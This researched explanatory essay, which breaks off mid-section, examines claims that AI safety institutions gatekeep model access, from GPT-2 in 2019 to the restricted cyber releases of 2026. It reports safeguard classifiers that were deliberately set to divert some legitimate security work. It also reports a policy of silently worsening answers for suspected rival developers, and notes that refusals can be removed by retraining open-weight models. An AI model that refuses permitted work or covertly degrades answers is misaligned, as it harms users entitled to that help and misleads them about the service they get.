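# Do AI safety researchers gatekeep access to AI models? The accusation, the replies and public trust in safety institutions

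## What the accusation says and whom it is aimed at

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said the company had no plan to make the model generally available and would provide it to roughly fifty organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase. Three days later Mehmet Yilmaz, a member of the security community who writes as cablepull, complained in *Open Letter* (2026) that Anthropic was handing an existential threat to "the most powerful corporations on the planet first".

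He used the word "existential", while Anthropic had written of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. His complaint is one version of a wider accusation, the gatekeeping claim, that safety staff and safety institutions decide who may use advanced AI models, and do so in ways that benefit large companies. A safety institution is any body whose job is to assess or reduce AI risk. Defenders of such bodies reply that some capabilities are too dangerous to give to everyone at once, and that safety staff have far less power than their accusers assume.

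### Ways of giving access to a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer needs to run it. People who hold the weights can run the model on their own machines, while everyone else has to send requests to someone who holds them.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts ways of releasing a model into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and describes the choice among them as a trade-off between concentrating power and reducing risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives examples on a similar scale: people can use the image generator Midjourney v7 only through its own application, outside programs can call Claude 4 through a paid interface, and anyone can download Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. The access arrangements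 at issue in 2026 differ most in how much access the provider can later withdraw.

| Arrangement | Who can use the model | What the provider can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Anyone who downloads the weights | Nothing that people have already copied |
| Paid interface (API) | Any customer; the model runs on machines the provider controls | All access, for one customer or for everyone |
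| Staged release | A widening circle of users, or everyone with a smaller version first | The steps still to come; earlier steps only if the weights stayed private |
| Restricted release | Organisations that the provider has chosen, with no general availability | The access of any organisation on the list |
| Trusted-access programme | Vetted users, for capabilities that stay blocked for everyone else | A user's vetted status, leaving ordinary access in place |
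| Safeguard classifier | Anyone, while a separate program screens requests and answers | A single answer, leaving the account in place |

Providers combine these. A classifier usually sits on top of a paid interface, and a trusted-access programme usually works by relaxing the classifier.

Open weights differ from other forms of access because the provider loses control of both the model and its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can switch off any safety tool that sits outside the model and can retrain the model to remove its built-in refusals. People have already published thousands of text models altered in this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the resulting spread of risk international and irreversible. However, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues,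 2025) notes that anyone who downloads the weights still needs computing infrastructure to run them, which puts very large models beyond the reach of most individuals.

A company that sells access to a model through a paid interface keeps the model and controls its use. The technical literature calls this structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes as offering capabilities through a channel where the developer can enforce rules, monitor use and revoke permission. A government can therefore order the developer to cut customers off, which would not work for a model that people had already downloaded. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off all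 customers from both because that was the simplest way to comply. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval, according to announcements listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* record.

A trusted-access programme changes what a model will do for a particular person. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates three levels of access with a request for a working attack on a published software flaw. The default GPT‑5.5 refuses or offers something harmless, such as a scanner for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes and documents the attack code but will not run it against a live address. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI gives to a smaller group under stronger checks, will also run it. These are OpenAI's own demonstrations, and the company adds that the Cyber version is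 mainly more permissive and not meant to be much more capable. People outside the programme therefore lack permission more than they lack a better model, whereas people excluded from a restricted release, such as that of Mythos Preview, cannot use the model at all.

Safeguard classifiers affect far more people because they screen requests to models that anyone can buy. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, gave Reuters the example of a college student who asks Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code. Fable 5 declines and a different model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to teiss' *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*. Penn also told Axios that the company had set the screen conservatively at launch, so that it would divert some legitimate security work too, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*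 (2026). By version 5.2, Anthropic was describing Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, offered to the public with safeguards, while vetted organisations could also use the capabilities those safeguards block.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) recalls the criticism of Anthropic for a policy that could silently worsen answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Such a policy also restricts access, but unlike a student who sees a refusal, the affected user may never find out.

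### Four kinds of safety institution

"The safety people" can mean employees of an AI company, civil servants, outside testers or campaigners, and these have different employers and different powers.

Laboratory safety teams work inside the companies. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, tests the company's models for dangerous abilities and published the technical account of what Mythos Preview had found. Government AI institutes also test frontier models. The two mentioned most often are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. RUSI observes that both have shifted their language from safety towards national security. The European Union's AI Office is a regulator with the legal power to demand access to a model.

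Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test models or safety practices and report on them. METR, an American non-profit, is the usual example, though it too depends on developers for access. An embedded evaluator has continuing, employee-like access inside a company. Research and campaign groups make up the rest. They include the Future of Life Institute, which publishes open letters, gives grants and lobbies on long-term risks. Such groups can delay a model only by persuading someone else to delay it.

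Yilmaz's letter shows how easily the target of the accusation can shift. He is angry about gatekeeping, but he addresses the laboratories and asks for stronger safety institutions. He wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, universities and neutral evaluators to test the claims made for Mythos, and his reading list includes the Future of Life Institute and the British institute.

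### Four claims inside the accusation

The gatekeeping claim bundles together four statements, each of which can be true or false whatever becomes of the others:

1. Safety staff delay the release of new models.
2. Restrictions on access favour large companies.
3. Those who warn of danger do so for their own advantage.
4. Safety institutions are neither independent of the companies nor accountable to the public.

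The claim about delay is causal, so a critic has to show that a model would have come out sooner if safety staff had had no say. A late release alone does not show that. When OpenAI announced GPT‑5.6 in June 2026, it said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. Alberto, in the newsletter essay *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*, still blamed Anthropic: "Anthropic wanted safety to be put above everything and now it is above us." He may be right that years of warnings prepared officials to intervene, but that would be influence over opinion, which is much weaker than the power to delay a release.

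Whether restrictions favour large companies depends on their effects, however good the intentions behind them. In *AGI is coming*, the developer Vonng went through the list of Mythos partners and complained that he could not use the model even if he was willing to pay. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that access to models had joined talent and data as a source of competitive advantage in cybersecurity. It proposed the sensible test of whether those with access find flaws and build products that those without it cannot match. If they do, the restrictions favour large companies even where they were justified.

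The accusation that AI companies warn of danger out of self-interest is about motive, which outsiders can rarely observe. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the Mythos restriction as "fear-based marketing", according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Machine Herald (2026). Days later, OpenAI restricted access to GPT‑5.5‑Cyber in a similar way. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, makes the accusation more carefully. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he said that many of these views are "very genuinely held" but that the firms voicing them are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals. Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that bind them or the body that applies those rules. It does not require bad faith, because sincere people can still help write rules that suit their employer.

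People also can't judge whether a warning is true from the motive behind it. Anthropic justified Project Glasswing as a way to give defenders a head start, a period in which they can use a capability to fix weaknesses before attackers obtain it. The strength of that reason depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, an essay on the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, reports that a company called Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. If that result holds widely, the added risk and the head start are both smaller than the announcement implied. The essay also expresses regret that Anthropic published no false alarm rate, without which outsiders can't judge how representative the successes were.

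Independence and accountability are different things, though critics tend to conflate them. An evaluator may lack independence because, as pgasawa's *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* says, the laboratories still decide who gets access, what is in scope and how much of the result becomes public. A state body may be independent of the companies and still answer to nobody outside government. For example, RUSI describes a US executive order of June 2026 that provides for early government access to models above a threshold that is itself classified. RUSI asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied access, and these questions apply to both cases. OpenAI seems to recognize the difficulty. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves"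 and proposes identity checks and objective criteria instead, though OpenAI still writes those criteria.

### Who is objecting, and to what

Much of the confusion comes from treating the critics as one group. Some are ordinary users who want the product. Alberto, a newsletter writer, counted himself among the "commoners" left out of the GPT‑5.6 preview and thought people outside the United States were even worse off. One newsletter writer is poor evidence of what the general public believes, but the complaint about geography recurs elsewhere. *Restricted Access to Advanced AI Models Raises Governance and Equity Concerns* (2026), from the Pakistani group Digital Rights Foundation, asks who defines a "legitimate" user when a company reserves a life-sciences model for trusted customers, and what happens to researchers outside Western institutions.

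Developers and security researchers disagree among themselves. Vonng wants to be able to buy Mythos, while Yilmaz wants outside scientists to test it before any favoured company gets it. Willison, who had no access either, granted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. But after looking at the flaws already repaired, he concluded, "I can live with that." The essay on Schneier's blog also accepts the caution, but objects to one private company deciding alone which infrastructure gets defended first. It calls for funded access for academics and civil society, but not for general release.

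Academics do not form a single bloc either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,555 papers from two fields: AI ethics, which has dealt mostly with injustice and tangible harms, and AI safety, which tries to anticipate risks from growing capabilities. They classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the tensions between the two. A language model did the scoring, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution, but the gap is very wide. Scholars also contradict each other on open weights. Seger and colleagues, whose work *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises, advised against unrestricted release of the most capable systems, whereas *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

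Politicians criticize gatekeeping but also do it themselves. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. The newsletter agreed that private companies should not make such decisions alone, but noted that the White House had no specific legal authority to block a release and no stated threshold for blocking one. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the outcome "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, want other people involved, namely workers and watchdogs.

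The safety community also complains about access. *Model access for third-parties*, a post on a forum where many safety researchers write, warns of a growing gap between what lab employees can do with a model and what outside researchers and auditors can do, and urges the community to make closing it a top priority. The classifiers that block the college student also block some of the people accused of gatekeeping. In the comments on the post, one researcher reports that cyber safeguards had become "a huge issue" for work on keeping AI systems under control. Another commenter, from METR, says that always working under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for the organisation.

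## How the accusation took shape, 2019 to 2025

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, critics compared the decision to OpenAI's refusal to release its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. OpenAI published the whole model nine months later, and the flood of machine-written lies it had warned about never came. Westemeier (2026), a student newspaper columnist, used this history to argue against Anthropic, though he granted that "Mythos is not GPT-2". The comparison is popular because GPT-2 provoked most of the objections that people still make. In the years between the two models, critics added charges of regulatory capture, ideological zeal and hidden financial interest.

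### GPT-2 and the first charge of hype

OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory when it announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model's 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI offered researchers a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. It feared that people would use the full model to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as fake news and spam. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, this was the first known case of a major research group keeping AI work secret for safety reasons.

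OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped only to limit how many organisations did so at first and to gain time for discussion. The announcement credited seven people, including Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, who helped dismiss OpenAI's chief executive in 2023.

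In May OpenAI adopted a staged release, with time to study the effects of each version before the next.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Let a few journalists try the full model |
| May | 355 million | Began sharing larger versions with outside research partners |
| August | 774 million | Had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
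| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | Had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far" |

Many researchers thought that OpenAI just wanted publicity. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the announcement a fear-mongering publicity stunt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists but not to academics, so headlines about a robot apocalypse appeared while independent researchers had nothing to test. EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with responsible disclosure in computer security, where researchers keep a flaw quiet until the manufacturer has fixed it, because no manufacturer could fix society's vulnerability to convincing fake text and OpenAI had set no date for publication. OpenAI later met part of this criticism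 by giving the full model to research partners, including teams at Cornell and the University of Texas.

Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, argued that secrecy hurt the students and academics with the fewest resources, while malicious groups could still rebuild the model from what OpenAI had published. On Twitter she called the decision "Malicious BS", according to a Verge article that The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted. Lawfare argued more generally that closed publication systematically favours large research institutions over small ones, but credited OpenAI with reducing that problem by sharing the model with partners. This argument was an early version of the claim that restrictions favour large companies, although in 2019 the people who felt shut out were mostly academics.

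In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, the Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang wrote that nobody can check an extraordinary claim without the code, and that OpenAI's example might end the field's habit of sharing. He also argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones such as Photoshop lose most of their power once everybody knows what they can do. He considered GPT-2 a deceptive technology, so he thought secrecy made it more dangerous, though he would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

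The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, answering that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Two OpenAI researchers, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, said only that they were not confident the good uses would outweigh the bad. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, took the danger of mass-produced text seriously, but he made the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) because he thought that case had received little careful attention.

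Outsiders soon built their own copies of GPT-2, which tested how much the delay could achieve. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, described his attempt in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had planned to publish his copy, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Two master's students at Brown University published the weights of theirs in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that they had no previous experience with language models, that they had reused much of another group's code, and that the computing would cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They published because many others could do the same and because such models help to detect machine-written text. Researchers were still downloading their copy of the training data nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate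 students* (2023).

Despite imitators, the delay held for about six months, partly because others chose to cooperate. In August OpenAI noted that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and the Allen Institute for AI had both adopted staged release for their own systems.

In November 2019, OpenAI published its findings on misuse in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The lead author was Irene Solaiman, who later drew up the six-level scale of release options. The team had watched public forums and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but nobody doing it. Those people showed little technical skill, and the team attributed their interest to the press coverage. If so, OpenAI's warning had attracted some of the attention the company feared.

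Nobody can tell from how little misuse was seen whether withholding GPT-2 was a mistake. Critics and defenders would both have expected little misuse of the full version, since it was unavailable for most of the period, and OpenAI admitted that it could not see every threat. Its partners' tests give better evidence about the final step, from the half-size version that was already public to the full model. According to OpenAI, readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the half-size version, and this small difference helped persuade the company to publish the full model. But a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, so the danger was real even if nobody had acted on it.

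OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3 (2020), private and sold access through a paid interface. In a later review, it reported finding the political disinformation it had worried about in 2019, along with misuse it had not expected, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies.

### 2023: secrecy, a leak and the charge of regulatory capture

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 through its own services and withheld much more than it had with GPT-2. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic AI tweeted that "we can call it shut on 'Open' AI", according to The Verge's report, as copied on downes.ca.

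Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been "flat out" wrong to share its research so openly, because AI would one day be too powerful to give away. Tim Boucher quoted the remark on his blog, timboucher.ca, and replied that this was a strong argument against leaving such a technology to a profit-seeking company.

A month later an interviewer at Stanford asked Sutskever whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or for money. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he answered that capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to be the reason. He said the field was in a "competitive phase" for now, and that safety would become the obvious reason later. He also gave the best argument for openness, that it keeps power from concentrating in the hands of those who build AI. Altman, according to The Decoder, pointed to safety as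 the main reason. Sutskever's answer supports the suspicion that companies cite safety for decisions they make on commercial grounds, and weakens the claim that safety staff were behind those decisions.

Meta tried a middle course with its model LLaMA, offering the weights to academics case by case under a research licence in February 2023. About a week later, VentureBeat reported, the weights appeared on the message board 4chan, and anyone could then download them. In June Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how the company had assessed the risks. They complained in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Hawley's office, that the model was now available to anybody "without monitoring or oversight".

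Open-source developers saw the letter as a threat. VentureBeat pointed out that Altman had appeared before Blumenthal's subcommittee three weeks earlier and agreed with calls for a new agency to regulate AI. To people who built on open models, it looked as if the head of the leading closed laboratory was asking for regulation while politicians questioned its most open competitor. Meta still released the next version, Llama 2, for commercial use in July.

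Howard (2023) turned this unease into a full argument the same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He criticised *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and raised the possibility of licences. Many of its authors had links to OpenAI or Google. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. In his view, a regulator that insists on safe models therefore has to deny the public access to the models themselves and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The few companies with full access then gain an enormous advantage in building the next model. A licensing board would make this worse, he argued, because its power to decide who may compete would make it an obvious target for regulatory capture.

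Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of models instead of their development. He also says that controlling the spread of models is impossible, which weakens his argument, because it is less clear why power would concentrate if weights leak easily. His answer is that the rich would train their own models and the unscrupulous would steal them, while law-abiding people went without. That is plausible, but it assumes that thieves would keep the weights to themselves, and whoever leaked LLaMA made it public.

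By then the warnings had become more extreme. In May 2023 Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In late October, days before a British government summit on AI safety, two researchers attacked such warnings as self-serving. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source software. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry".

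Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. His departure didn't fit the idea of a corporate plot. LeCun's own employer, Meta, had a commercial interest too, since it had based much of its AI strategy on open models. But financial interests on both sides do not make the charge false, and LeCun was right that the companies were lobbying.

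Both men signed a joint statement on AI safety and openness that Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published on 31 October. The signatories acknowledged that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight corporate control could prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They presented openness as a safety policy in its own right, so supporters of openness no longer had to argue as though they opposed safety.

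### The OpenAI board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman. It said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and people speculated about the reason. Fortune (2023) relayed reports about Q*, a research project that some people took for a breakthrough. The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*, a podcast whose host had tested GPT-4 before its release, discussed what might have triggered the dismissal and why the board would not explain it. Within days roughly 650 of the company's 700 employees had signed a letter urging the board to resign, according to The Daily Beast's *OpenAI Co-Founder Is Very Sorry About Sam Altman’s Shock Firing*. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, publicly said he regretted it. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

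The directors' reasons for dismissing Altman emerged slowly. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had not disclosed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund and had misinformed directors about the company's safety processes. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises an article in The Atlantic that drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. According to the summary, Altman had seemed to be trying to get round safety procedures for convenience, and the board had found that he had not been open about a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed releases. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concern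 about product safety or the pace of development.

These accounts are compatible. Safety was one of the subjects on which the directors felt misled, but there is little sign that they dismissed Altman to stop a particular model. Many people still blamed safety advocates. Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, and she and another director, Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism could have held back the benefits of AI. The board's silence made such claims easy to believe. Safety advocates were now also accused of being ideologues willing to wreck a successful company, although the directors had lost the dispute within a week.

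### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, which shifted the argument over openness to legal duties. In its final form the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut down models under their control, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks on infrastructure. A company that modified a covered model took on these duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The state's attorney general could sue companies that failed to meet them.

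Wiener argued that the bill asked the richest developers to do little more than the safety testing they had already promised. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, supported it. Opponents worried most about open weights, because a developer cannot supervise a model after publishing it and might decide not to publish. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and start-up founder, wrote in Fortune that the bill would harm open development, universities and small companies. Amendments addressed part of this complaint. A start-up that spent $5 million adapting a Llama model, for example, would have had no duties as its developer. But the original developer could still have been sued over what others later did with the weights.

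Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, which is not what the theory of regulatory capture would predict. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic first asked for changes and then wrote to the governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs. The bill is a poor example of incumbents writing their own rules, even if, as a critic could argue, large companies would prefer a federal licence to the threat of lawsuits in California.

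Critics had a stronger case against Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm had co-sponsored the bill. In July 2024 Gray Swan, a company he had co-founded, began selling tools for testing the safety of AI models, and opponents said that he would profit from a law that required audits. Hendrycks gave up his shares and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to do the same. He had a conflict of interest until then, and he should have dealt with it before the bill's final months. But it does not show that he supported the bill for money, since he had warned of catastrophic risk for years before the company existed.

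Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This was his main stated reason, rather than the risk of shutting out small developers. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, which was close to Howard's view that governments should regulate uses.

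### 2025: the White House and the subpoenas

The accusation reached the White House in October 2025. In his essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark, by then Anthropic's head of policy, had described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and admitted he was deeply afraid. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

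Clark replied that working with start-ups had shaped Anthropic's views on regulation, and that the company wanted a federal standard. A week later, Amodei wrote in a longer statement that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported SB 53, a California transparency law whose main requirements do not apply to developers with annual revenue below $500 million. That exemption is a good answer to the claim that SB 53 protects incumbents from small rivals, but a weaker one to Sacks's wider complaint about the whole run of state bills and the mood behind them. Sacks offered little evidence that Anthropic had caused either.

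In the same month, safety campaigners accused OpenAI of intimidation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the small advocacy group Encode, wrote on 10 October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner with a subpoena from the company. OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047 and campaigned for SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven non-profits that had received such demands.

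OpenAI had issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side and that it was reasonable to ask who funded the group. Calvin said that Musk did not. Kwon's explanation might justify questions about money, but it does not explain why OpenAI needed Encode's correspondence about SB 53, a bill unrelated to the lawsuit. OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

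## The restricted releases of 2026: who got access and who decided

By the end of 2025 the dispute was mostly about bills, lobbying and motives. In 2026 companies and the US government began to withhold finished models from people willing to pay for them, which made it possible to check who lost access, for how long and who made the decision. Companies imposed four of the five restrictions in the table below, one of them at the government's request. The government imposed the fifth, which was the most sweeping, against Anthropic's wishes.

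| Model or function | Who went without it | Who decided | Stated ground | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Everyone except about 50 organisations, later about 200 | Anthropic | The model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | From 7 April |
| Fable 5's answers on cybersecurity, most biology and chemistry, and building frontier models | All users of Fable 5 | Anthropic | Misuse by attackers; faster progress by developers with weaker safeguards | From 9 June |
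| The whole of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Foreign nationals under the order, every customer in practice | US government; Anthropic extended the cut to everyone in order to comply | National security, without details | From 12 June; Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
| GPT‑5.6 | Everyone except a small group of trusted partners | OpenAI | A request from the US government | From June |
| The strongest cyber functions of GPT‑6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model | Everyone except a small group of testers | OpenAI | A "critical" cyber rating under OpenAI's own rules | From September |

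### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it named eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. All of them are large companies except the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not list them in its announcement. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks.

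Anthropic justified the restriction by pointing out that in those weeks the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and allowed an attacker to crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread before long, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely.

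Like OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic set no date for a wider release. It said it would offer models of this class to all its users once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous answers, and it planned to test these first on a less capable model in its Opus series. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to cover the partners' initial use of the model. After that, the model would cost $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials, but Glasswing was the company's own scheme. Anthropic suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be better placed to run such work in the medium term.

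The complaint that Glasswing left out open-source maintainers, the often unpaid people who look after freely shared software, is only partly right. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner. Its *Introducing Project Glasswing* presented the scheme as a way of giving maintainers advanced AI, and reported that Anthropic had donated $2.5 million to the open-source security groups Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers could also apply for access through an existing Anthropic programme, and the other partners could use the model to scan open-source code as well as their own. However, the foundation's partnership did not give the model to every maintainer whose project it supports. A volunteer with a widely used library still had to apply, or wait for an organisation with access to scan the code.

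The first large expansion came eight weeks later, on 2 June, when Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Many came from industries the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that Samsung and NATO were among the newcomers, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

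Anthropic admitted this was far from enough. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, and that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months. But it said general release required safeguards that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built.

### The executive order of 2 June

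President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security hours after Anthropic announced the expansion, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that he had been expected to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting AI executives to attend.

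The order, whose text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified method for testing how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary arrangement with developers, who could:

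- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days therefore come before the restricted release, not just the public one. A developer that followed the whole procedure would give a model first to the government, then to partners it had chosen with the government's help, and only later to ordinary customers. The order does not require developers to do this. Trump also included a clause that bars reading these provisions as authorising compulsory licensing or advance approval of new models.

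Other parts of the order were meant to spread access. Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help public agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. His examples were rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are much smaller than the companies on Anthropic's first list. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

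### Fable 5 and the safeguard that users could not see

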